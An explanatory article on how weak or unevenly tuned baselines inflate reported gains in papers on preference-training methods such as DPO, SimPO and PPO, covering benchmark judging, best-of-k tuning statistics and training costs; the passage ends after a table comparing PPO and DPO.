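# Weak Baselines and Overstated Gains in Research on AI Alignment Methods

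## How an alignment method is compared with a baseline

Alignment methods for language models are training procedures that bring a model's answers closer to what people want from it. A model fresh from pre-training can do little more than continue a text, so developers train it further, first on example answers and then on judgments about which of two answers is better. Researchers have proposed many competing methods for the second step since 2023. The paper introducing each method usually contains a table in which the new method scores higher than the older ones.

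A baseline is an older method that researchers compare with a new one to show that the new one is better, either by running the older method or by quoting an existing score for it. The reported gain is the new method's score minus the baseline's, so a lower baseline score increases the gain as much as a higher score for the new method does. A baseline is weak if it scores below what the same method reaches when set up well, or if the researchers chose it although a stronger known method was available.

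### From the starting model to the results table

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared methods using a design that is still common. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), for example, used the same two training datasets and the same two main benchmarks. Meng and colleagues began with two openly available base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train each model to imitate the answers in UltraChat, a collection of about 200,000 conversations. After SFT, a model can hold a conversation, but it has not yet been trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

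The preference pairs came from the dataset that *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of them marked as preferred based on an AI model's ratings rather than people's. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent open dataset of synthetic preferences.

Meng and colleagues then trained nine new models from each SFT model, one with their own method, SimPO, and eight with baselines. All nine went through the pairs once, in batches of 128. Besides the method, the models differed in the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights) and the constants in each method's formula. These are hyperparameters, which researchers have to set before training because the model does not learn them from the data. Meng and colleagues searched for good values separately for every method.

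Each trained model then answered a fixed list of prompts, and another language model, the LLM judge, compared each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge chose its answer over the reference. For Llama-3-8B, the win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 were 6.2% for the SFT model, 18.2% for the DPO model and 22.0% for the SimPO model. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, they were 3.3%, 15.9% and 23.4%. The reported gain of SimPO over DPO was therefore 3.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

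### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the baseline in most of these tables. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, developers first train a reward model to score the quality of answers. They then train the language model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' output distributions differ.

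This trade-off has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the model: it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The usual formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, uses nothing but the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model. For one preference pair it is

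loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can represent the probability that y_w is preferred to y_l. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

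The constant β sets how far the model must move from the reference model before the loss becomes small. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the winner by 2 and lowered that of the loser by 3, a gap of 5. The loss was 0.69 at the start, when the two models were identical. With β = 0.1, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. With β = 0.01, σ(0.05) is 0.51 and the loss falls only to 0.67, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point, with the risk that it fits quirks of the preference data.

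Meng and colleagues searched a range of β values for DPO, and no single value is right everywhere. They report that a smaller β could raise win rates with their Mistral SFT model, while a large one worked better in some other settings. A DPO baseline that uses a β chosen by someone else may therefore be unintentionally weak. In the original DPO paper, it was the new method that received little tuning. Rafailov and colleagues did not seriously tune β for DPO in their summarization test, so if anything they understated their gain.

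The reference model matters too. It ties DPO to the quality of the SFT stage, and it takes up memory and time. Much of the later work tries to get rid of it or to change the shape of the loss. The methods that come up most often differ from DPO as follows:

- PPO-based training (PPO is Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm) keeps the separate reward model and lets the language model write fresh answers during training, which the reward model scores.
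- SimPO drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and asks the winner to lead by a set margin, γ.
- ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, proposed, folds everything into one stage by adding to the SFT loss a term that favours the winner's odds over the loser's, again without a reference model.
- IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaces the logistic curve with a squared error, so that training aims at a fixed lead over the reference model's own gap and not at an ever larger one.
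- KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, does without pairs and learns from single answers that carry a label of good or bad.

### The judged benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the reference answers and also serves as the judge, giving for each prompt a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. (The benchmark's own literature calls GPT-4 Turbo the "baseline model". It is a fixed yardstick, the same for every method in the table, and has nothing to do with baselines in the sense above. Nor is it the reference model of the DPO loss.)

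Language-model judges favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by giving GPT-4 Turbo different instructions about length. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for length, the paper fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. With this correction, the win rates under the same two instructions were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The AlpacaEval 2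 figures quoted here are all length-controlled.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, drew Arena-Hard's 500 prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, keeping those that a language model rated as specific, complex and demanding of expertise. The reference answers come from an older GPT-4. The judge grades each comparison twice on a five-point scale, once with the answers in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model for about $20. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard scores without a length correction. This may explain why, with Mistral-Instruct, a baseline called CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6% to 21.0% but trailed it by more than eight points on AlpacaEval 2. Across their experiments, CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

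### What the table leaves out

Here is an invented results table. A published table would often show only the two left columns and put the rest in captions and appendices, or omit it.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Who ran it | Settings tried | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8 | the paper's authors | 1 | shared |
| DPO | 17 | the paper's authors | 1 | shared |
| ORPO | 12 | copied from an earlier paper | not stated | other starting model |
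| New method | 21 | the paper's authors | 24 | shared |

In the comparison on the left, the new method scores four points higher than DPO and nine points higher than ORPO. How meaningful these differences are depends on the answers to four questions.

A baseline figure may come from another group's experiment, as the ORPO figure does. Hong and colleagues' own main table mixes their runs with figures from the official leaderboard, which they mark with an asterisk. Running the baseline oneself does not guarantee a sound comparison either. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2 with DPO, the model's outputs could not be scored, and they took this as support for ORPO. It is at least as likely that the DPO run had gone wrong, since other groups had trained working Llama-2 models with DPO by then.

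A method's tuning budget is the number of settings tried for it. In the invented table, DPO got 1 setting and the method compared with it got 24. DPO might reach 18 or 21 at its best, but we can't tell from the table. Meng and colleagues warn that earlier papers may have had poor baselines for this reason, and they tuned all of theirs. Even so, the ranges they list allow up to 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO, though they do not say that they ran every one. Their learning rates went no higher than 0.000001, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend five times that for KTO. This is only a reason to doubt the KTO row, because the recommendation may be newer than the SimPO experiments and one of KTO's authors helped with the KTO runs.

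Everything in the experiment except the method should be the same for the method and its baseline: starting model, data, prompt format, scoring, and decoding (the rules by which the model picks its words). Decoding settings vary from paper to paper. On AlpacaEval 2, *RainbowPO* (2024) fixed the temperature, which governs how random the choice of words is, at 0.7 for every model. Meng and colleagues used 0.9 for Llama 3 and 0.5 for one of their Mistral models. Comparing a win rate from one of these papers with a win rate from the other would mix the effect of temperature with the effect of the method.

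A comparison table can also leave methods out. The invented table has no PPO, and neither does the real one in the SimPO paper, where Meng and colleagues point to existing studies comparing DPO with PPO and leave their own comparison to future work. Readers who see a method beat everything in a table can easily forget that someone chose which methods to include.

### Three claims from one table

Readers use such tables to support claims of very different strength. The most modest claim is that one model is better than another. It depends only on whether the two models' scores are right, not on how well DPO was tuned. The best-known result in the SimPO paper supports a claim of this type. Meng and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemma-2-9B that scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.1% for the original, and ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, compared with 36th.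 By these measures it is a better chat model, but its preference pairs were labeled by a stronger reward model than the one used in the main comparison, so the 21-point gain is not due to SimPO alone.

Showing that the *method* is better also requires the same starting model and data, comparable tuning, and a difference larger than chance produces between runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). The 3.8-point gain over DPO on Llama-3-8B is evidence of this kind, but it is small next to what the starting model contributes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for conversation, scored 26.0% before SimPO or DPO was applied, more than any of the nine methods reached from the plain base model. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. A claim that one method is better also needs to name the test, because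 a method can lead on one test and trail on another. Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO 13.5 points ahead of DPO on a set of school mathematics problems, while in the SimPO paper KTO is behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings.

The largest claim is that the field has advanced, so that developers can now do something they could not do before. To support it, a new method must beat the best method already known, run in the best way anyone knows. A series of papers that each report a gain over DPO is not enough, as the SimPO table shows. The table includes seven baselines besides DPO, several of which were introduced with reported gains over it, but only R-DPO, a variant with a length penalty, ever beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and never by more than 2.3 points. Later researchers can test the claim directly by rerunning published methods under one common protocol. Gorbatovski and colleagues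 did this and found that the reported advantages over DPO often disappear.

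## How trying more settings for one method produces a gain

In the invented table, the new method was tried with 24 settings and DPO with one. Suppose the two methods are equally good, so that a setting picked at random does as well on average with either method. The new method will still score higher almost every time, and by about as much as in the table.

### The best of k tries

Suppose a researcher picks a setting at random from a sensible range, trains a model with it and scores the model. Let F(y) be the probability that the score is y or lower. If the researcher does this k times independently and keeps only the best score, that score is y or lower only if all k scores are, which has probability F(y)^k. If a run can score above y, F(y) is below 1, so F(y)^k shrinks as k grows. The expected best score therefore rises with k, even though the method has not changed.

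If one of two equally good methods gets 24 tries and the other gets 1, each of the 25 tries is equally likely to score highest, so the method with 24 tries has a 96% chance (24/25) of getting the top score. With 24 tries against 4, the chance is 86%. These probabilities are the same for any distribution of scores, but the size of the gain depends on how much scores vary from try to try. The following table assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

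| Tries | Expected best score, in points above the average run | Chance of beating a single run of an equally good method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 80% |
| 12 | 3.3 | 92% |
| 24 | 3.9 | 96% |
| 48 | 4.5 | 98% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 99% |

The best of 24 tries beats a single run by 3.9 points on average, which is nearly all of the four-point gain in the invented table. If the baseline gets four tries, the difference falls to 1.8 points, so three extra runs remove more than half of the spurious gain. Going from 48 tries to 100 raises the average best score by only half a point.

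The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the uneven search ranges in the SimPO paper could matter. If Meng and colleagues ran all 48 combinations for SimPO and all 12 for DPO, and the standard deviation was 2 points, SimPO would lead by about 1.2 points even if the two methods were equally good. They reported a lead of 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, so the extra combinations could explain about a third of the lead, but probably not all of it.

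Real searches differ from this model, mostly in ways that make the effect smaller. Researchers usually try settings on a grid, where neighboring settings tend to score alike, so 24 grid points raise the best score less than 24 independent tries would. A carefully chosen default is also better than a random setting. If DPO's default scores 2 points above its average, the 3.9-point gain shrinks to 1.9 points.

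The spread may also narrow as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pre-trained language models of different sizes with randomly drawn settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one such setting 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. Alignment papers mostly use models with billions of parameters, so unequal tuning budgets might matter less in them. But the study measured pre-training loss, and win rates after preference training may behave differently.

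### Better settings and lucky runs

A run can score highest in a search because its setting is good or by chance. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) describes a run's score as g(x) + E, where g(x) is the average score of setting x over many trainings and E is the chance variation from the seed. The paper tests this description on three tasks (pre-training a small Llama model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier), with 1,024 random settings for each. For the image classifier, the researchers also picked eight settings, ranging from the best to the worst, and retrained each 128 times. Except at the worst settings, the repeated scores followed a normal distribution with about the same standard deviation, around 0.12 percentage points of error.

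Suppose that in the example above, settings account for three quarters of the variance in scores and seeds for one quarter. If both effects are normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average run splits in the same proportion, so 2.9 of the 3.9 points come from a better setting and 1.0 from a lucky seed. Rerunning the winning setting with a new seed would keep only the 2.9 points, on average.

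The lucky part of the gain is a well-known statistical bias. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that when each score is right on average but noisy, the highest score is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option, and usually higher. Luck makes up a larger share of the gain in longer searches because the average score g(x) has a ceiling. Once a search has found settings close to that ceiling, further tries mainly find luckier seeds.

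Researchers can remove luck with fairly little extra compute by retraining the winning setting with a few new seeds and reporting the average. Scoring the original winning model on prompts that weren't used to choose the setting removes the luck that came from the prompts, but not the luck of the seed. A model that came out well by chance is still a good model, which is enough to support the claim that one model beats another, but the next training run with the same setting will not repeat the lucky result.

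The other 2.9 points are not evidence for the method, even though they look like a solid result because they hold up on new prompts and with new seeds. DPO had equally good settings that nobody tried, so only tuning the baseline removes this part of the gain.

### Expected validation performance

Researchers who keep the scores of all their runs can work out afterwards how well they would have done with a smaller budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting this as a curve of expected validation performance, which is the expected best score from n runs, for every n up to the number made. Validation data are the held-out examples on which researchers compare settings. Plotting the curve requires no extra training.

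Let B be the number of runs and v_1 ≤ v_2 ≤ … ≤ v_B their scores in ascending order. The share of runs that score v_i or lower is i/B, which serves as an estimate of F. Putting it into F^n gives

expected best of n ≈ Σ v_i · [ (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n ], summed over i = 1 to B

The bracket is the estimated probability that v_i is the highest of n tries. If four runs have win rates of 14, 16, 17 and 21, the estimate for n = 1 is their mean, 17. For n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 18.4. If a paper reports only the 21, readers can't tell that someone with two tries should expect a best result about 2.6 points lower.

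Dodge and colleagues applied the formula to comparisons of text classifiers and found that the winner often depended on the budget. When the task was to sort film reviews into five grades, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 tries, and a neural network did better with larger budgets. They also retested four models from the paper that introduced the SciTail dataset and a new model for it. The simplest baseline's expected score reached its published figure after 2 tries, while the new model needed 20. With a large budget, all four models did substantially better than published, and their ranking changed with the budget. These results would be expected if the original experimenters had spent longer tuning their own model, but Dodge and colleagues could only guess at how the models were originally tuned.

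Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives too low a value on average whenever n is larger than 1, because it draws runs with replacement. In the example with four runs, a quarter of the imagined pairs are the same run twice, which is really a budget of one. Tang and colleagues instead average over sets of different runs, so the weight of v_i becomes C(i−1, n−1) / C(B, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 2 this gives 18.8, compared with 18.4 from the first formula.

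The bias can reverse a ranking. In a simulation based on real tuning results for two document classifiers, one was harder to tune but better after enough tries. With 25 runs each, the original formula on average ranked the wrong classifier higher for budgets of 20 to 25 tries. Tang and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs and is the usual way to put error bars on such estimates. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

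In their reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted the proof but still recommended the original formula. The corrected formula is right on average, but its estimates vary more from one set of runs to the next. When they drew small sets of 15 to 30 runs from 100 real runs of two classifiers, the corrected formula gave the worse classifier the higher estimate more often than the original did. They made this comparison at n = B, where the corrected formula returns the highest observed score (21 in the example), which is the number most papers print.

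The choice between the formulas matters less than the number of runs. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two different samples of 25 runs from the data of Tang and colleagues. Under either formula, the two samples led to opposite conclusions about whether the harder-to-tune classifier ever overtakes the other. They propose drawing a confidence band around the whole curve. With 48 runs per model, they showed that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor DeBERTa at every budget, but the difference between those two models is large.

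The formulas also assume that researchers draw settings at random from a fixed range, and the result depends on that range. Dodge and colleagues stress that equal numbers of tries don't guarantee a fair comparison, since people who know a method well will search a better range. When budgets are unequal, they say the result stands if the method with the smaller budget wins, because more tries would only have helped it. Otherwise, the winner's advantage may come from the method, the larger budget or both.

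### How unevenly researchers tune

Applying that rule requires knowing the budgets, which papers often leave out. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% gave the range searched.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, gives an extreme example of how tuning can produce a gain. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, ran seven neural recommenders on three datasets, once with untuned settings and once with settings tuned over 10 to 50 search steps per model. The scores below are nDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the top ten suggestions match what users liked.

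| Dataset | Best tuned model | Worst tuned model | Best untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Epinions (trust between users) | 0.149 | 0.031 | 0.015 |

On every dataset, the worst of the tuned models beat the best of the untuned ones. A paper could therefore have presented any of the seven models as the new state of the art, including one that scores at most a third as high as the best model in a fair comparison.

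The contrast is extreme because Shehzad and Jannach picked the untuned values arbitrarily, by hand, from within the search ranges. They argue that baseline settings in many papers are about as haphazard, for instance because they come from code written for another dataset. But default settings have usually worked for someone, while some of these untuned runs plainly failed. One model scored 0.006 on the film data untuned and 0.294 tuned.

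Berling, Svahn and Said (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Defaults in Recommender System Evaluation*, found a milder and probably more typical effect. They compared the default settings of RecBole, a widely used framework, with the best settings from a full grid search for six models, also on MovieLens-1M. Tuning raised the score of one model, NeuMF, by 21% and the scores of the others by less than 5%. Even after tuning, NeuMF scored 0.227, below all five other models at their defaults. But uneven tuning could change the order of closely matched models. SGL beat MultiVAE by 0.249 to 0.240 when both ran at their defaults, but a tuned MultiVAE reached 0.252 and would have beaten an untuned SGL. This second case is more relevant to alignment research, where researchers usually claim small leads for new methods over closely related ones.

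Berling and colleagues mainly studied a hidden rule in the RecBole framework. Version 1.2.0 ends a random or Bayesian search once ten settings have failed to improve the score, and neither the main documentation nor the configuration files mention this. For models with 45 to 100 possible settings, the search typically ended after 10 to 12. A researcher could therefore honestly report a search over 100 settings when only 12 had been tried. Stopping early made little difference in these experiments, lowering NeuMF's score by at most about 3% and having no noticeable effect on SGL's. The harm would be greater if researchers tuned the baselines through the framework but their own method with their own code. Berling and colleagues suspect that other frameworks have similar hidden rules, but they examined only RecBole.

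Shehzad and Jannach also read 21 papers on new recommenders from five leading conference series in 2022. Only two documented the search ranges, tuning procedure and final settings for every model on every dataset. Six gave no information about how they chose the baselines' settings. Ten shared working code, but none of that code included the baselines or the tuning. Shehzad and Jannach point out that missing documentation doesn't prove that researchers skipped the tuning, and that their own earlier papers had the same gaps.

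In recent alignment papers, baseline tuning ranges from a single setting to a broad search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers commonly compare the best variant of a new method, found by grid search, with a default baseline at fixed settings. *GAW-PO* (2026), for example, runs DPO at β = 0.1 and IPO at τ = 0.1, explaining that the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. But the two losses have different shapes, so there is no reason to expect the best τ to match the best β, and the IPO result is weak evidence of how good IPO is.

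*Pre-DPO* (2025) reports a more even search in two stages. The first stage covered seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, all at one learning rate. The second covered four more learning rates for each method's two best settings. DPO had 15 runs in total and SimPO had 20, a difference that hardly matters by the arithmetic above.

*SimPER* (2025) used ranges modeled on those of the SimPO paper, so SimPO again had up to four times as many combinations as DPO. This looks lopsided, but the method that the paper proposes has no constants of its own, so its authors tuned only the learning rate, with four values. Here the new method had the smallest budget, and by the rule of Dodge and colleagues its reported gains can't be an effect of extra tries. (They could still owe something to formulas that the authors tried and dropped while designing the method. Those are tries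 too, and papers almost never count them.)

### Methods that are easier to tune

One reasonable objection to giving every method a long search is that it would hide how much each method depends on its settings. Few users of an alignment method can do 24 training runs. If one method works well at almost any setting and another only in a narrow range, most users will do better with the first, even if both reach the same score at their best.

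Ahrabian and colleagues tested this directly by training Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on preference data about safety and helpfulness. They used DPO, SimPO and their own variant of DPO, LN-DPO, which divides each log-ratio in the loss by the length of the answer. A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers to prompts from a different dataset. For each method, they searched a grid of settings and looked at the whole spread of results as well as the best one.

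The three methods performed similarly at their best settings. The average reward score of LN-DPO's best model was 0.3% higher than that of DPO's best, and SimPO's was 2.7% higher. In a direct comparison of answers, SimPO's best model won 51.1% of the time against DPO's best and lost 47.5%. Ahrabian and colleagues then repeated the comparison using, for each method, the setting that beat only three quarters of that method's other settings. SimPO then won 54.3% of the time and lost 44.3%, which increased its lead from 3.6 percentage points to 10. LN-DPO's lead over DPO grew from less than half a point to 6. Many DPO settings produced models that scored below the SFT model they started from.

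The small lead at the top is weak evidence for SimPO, since its grid had 24 combinations of β and γ while DPO's had five values of β. The larger lead further down is more informative, because a longer search raises the best score but not the 75th-percentile score. However, that lead depends on the ranges searched. DPO's β ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, and SimPO's only from 1.0 to 2.5. A method will look fragile if its range includes many bad settings. Ahrabian and colleagues found that β = 0.05 combined good scores with stability for DPO, so the average over the whole range doesn't represent the results of someone who starts near that value. DPO is probably more sensitive than SimPO in this set-up, but how much more depends on the ranges chosen.

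Ease of tuning can be a real benefit, but it does not justify giving the new method more tries. A method that is easy to tune should do well with few tries. To show this, researchers can give both methods the same small budget, or plot expected validation performance against the number of tries and see which method's curve rises faster. Comparing the best of 24 tries with a single default run doesn't distinguish an easy method from one that needed all 24. Robustness in one set-up also may not carry over to another. In the *GAW-PO* experiments, SimPO did not learn at all with the learning rate from its official implementation, and only a run at twice that rate gave a usable baseline.

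## What training costs do to the choice of baselines

Giving every method the same tuning budget would remove most of the spurious gains that uneven tuning produces. It would also cost far more than tuning the new method and running each baseline once. The cost of a comparison is

cost = methods × settings × seeds × starting models × (training cost + judging cost per run)

Because the factors multiply, doubling both the settings and the seeds quadruples the cost. Researchers can save money by cutting any factor, but readers of a results table are least likely to notice when fewer settings were tried for the baselines.

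### The bill for an 8-billion-parameter model

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each configuration took 3 to 6 hours on eight A100s (Nvidia data-center GPUs with 80 GB of memory each). That is 24 to 48 GPU-hours per configuration, and the estimates below use the midpoint, 36.

GPU prices vary. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of reserving an eight-A100 machine from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. If we round that to $2, a training run of 36 GPU-hours costs $72. Judging the trained model once on Arena-Hard adds about $20, for a total of about $92.

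The table applies the formula to nine methods, the number in the SimPO paper.

| Comparison of nine methods | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default run each | 9 | 324 | $830 | 1.7 days |
| 24 settings each | 216 | 7,776 | $19,900 | 41 days |
| 24 settings, 3 seeds per setting | 648 | 23,328 | $59,600 | 122 days |
| The same for 4 starting models | 2,592 | 93,312 | $238,500 | 486 days |

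Newer hardware lowers these figures somewhat. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, assumes that an H100, the A100's successor, costs about $3 an hour. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 32 days on eight H100s and 77 days on eight A100s. If preference training speeds up by the same factor, a run would cost about $45 instead of $72.

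Researchers can also avoid the most expensive rows by training each setting with one seed instead of three, then retraining only the winning setting with two new seeds. With four starting models, this takes 936 runs instead of 2,592 and costs about $86,000.

Suppose a researcher has invented a method and already done its 24 runs, so only the baselines add to the cost. Running each of eight baselines once with default settings costs about $740 and takes a day and a half on eight GPUs. Tuning the baselines as thoroughly as the new method costs about $17,700 and takes 36 days on the same GPUs.

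Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days in total, which would cost about $31,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. They still limited some searches to save compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tried three learning rates for DPO but only one for SimPO, with six values of β for DPO and seven for SimPO.

### Why PPO costs more than DPO

These estimates assume that every method costs about as much to run as DPO. PPO costs several times more, for three reasons.

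The first is memory. DPO needs two models, the one being trained and a frozen reference model. PPO usually needs those two plus a reward model, which scores finished answers, and a value model, which predicts that score from an unfinished answer and must also be trained. With the usual optimizer, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a frozen model takes 2. If each model has 7 billion parameters, DPO needs about 126 GB and PPO about 252 GB, plus memory for the text being processed. DPO therefore needs at least two 80 GB GPUs and PPO at least four.

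The second reason is that PPO trains on answers that the model writes during training. Each step goes as follows:

1. The language model writes an answer to every prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the program subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model.
3. The program compares the result with the value model's predictions. The difference, called the advantage, estimates how much better or worse each token turned out than expected.
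4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also corrects the value model.

DPO skips the first three steps because its answers and preference labels already exist. Writing answers is slow because the model produces one token at a time, whereas it can process a finished answer in a single pass. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that writing took more than 95% of PPO's training time. With a 13-billion-parameter model and about 60,000 prompts, PPO ran for three days on 256 Google TPU chips, after some 10 hours of training for the reward model. DPO took 9 hours. Including the reward model, PPO therefore used about nine times as much compute if both methods ran on the same number of chips, and about eighteen times as much if DPO ran on the smaller 128-chip system that the researchers also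 used.

The third reason is that PPO has more settings than DPO. DPO users mainly choose β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. PPO users also choose the sampling temperature, the number of answers per prompt, the number of updates per batch, a limit on the size of each update and the weight of the value model's loss. PPO implementations also differ. Ivison and colleagues compared five open implementations, including their own, on eight features, such as whether to normalize rewards, and no two matched on all eight.

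If a PPO run takes nine times as many GPU-hours as a DPO run, trying 24 PPO settings takes 7,776 GPU-hours. Trying 24 settings for each of the nine methods in the table above takes the same amount, so adding a well-tuned PPO baseline would double the total.

Faster training can weaken the baseline. When Ivison and colleagues had the model write answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, PPO training time fell from 60 hours to 12, but the average score dropped from 61.7 to 61.1. PPO's average lead over DPO in their main experiment was only 0.7 points, so a 0.6-point drop could have hidden most of that lead.

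A newer algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), saves memory by omitting the value model. It generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Generating those answers still takes time. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO took about six times as long as SFT and used two GPUs instead of one.

### How researchers save

Li compared post-training methods in about 240 runs that took 235 H100-hours and cost about $705. The runs averaged just under one GPU-hour each, which made the study far cheaper than the comparisons costed above. It used almost every common way to cut costs, and each has its own risk.

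One way to reduce training costs is to use small models. Li ran most of the experiments on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, SimPO scored 38.7% at 1.5 billion parameters, the lowest of five methods, and 85.8% at 7 billion, the highest. A researcher who could afford to train only the smaller model would have drawn the opposite conclusion about SimPO.

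Another way to save compute is to use default settings. Li compared DPO with 19 variants at fixed settings, explaining that tuning each one would have multiplied the number of runs. None of the variants significantly beat DPO, but the comparison could not show whether any would have done so with tuning. For example, Li ran SimPO at β = 0.1, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β values for SimPO were between 0.5 and 2 in four set-ups. SimPO's poor results on small models may therefore be partly due to this setting.

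Researchers can also train **adapters**, small sets of added weights, and leave the model's own weights frozen. This avoids most of the memory use for gradients and the optimizer. Li used adapters at 7 billion parameters because full training did not fit on the available hardware. At 3 billion, where Li tried both, adapters made little difference. SFT scored 18.0% with adapters and 18.4% with full training, while DPO scored 16.0% with adapters and 14.4% with full training.

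Two full DPO runs at 3 billion parameters, identical except for the seed, scored 16.5% and 12.4%, so running only one seed is risky. Extra seeds help only if the code uses them. In Li's original runs, a bug kept the data in the same order regardless of the seed, so most repeated runs of SFT and the preference methods were exact copies.

Leaving out PPO and similar methods is the largest single saving. Li ran no reinforcement learning at 3 or 7 billion parameters because each run needed two GPUs. The SimPO paper has no PPO baseline either. These omissions matter most if PPO would have beaten the methods each paper reports.

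### What happened when researchers ran PPO

Two studies from 2024 compared PPO and DPO directly. In one, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues pointed out that developers had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude, while DPO often achieved the best results on academic benchmarks. They suspected that PPO did badly in academic work because researchers hadn't set it up well.

They tested both methods on dialogue, safety and programming. They also ran an iterative version of DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO training continues on the new pairs.

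| Task and model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming, Code Llama 34B | Problems solved | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Contest programming, Code Llama 34B | Problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

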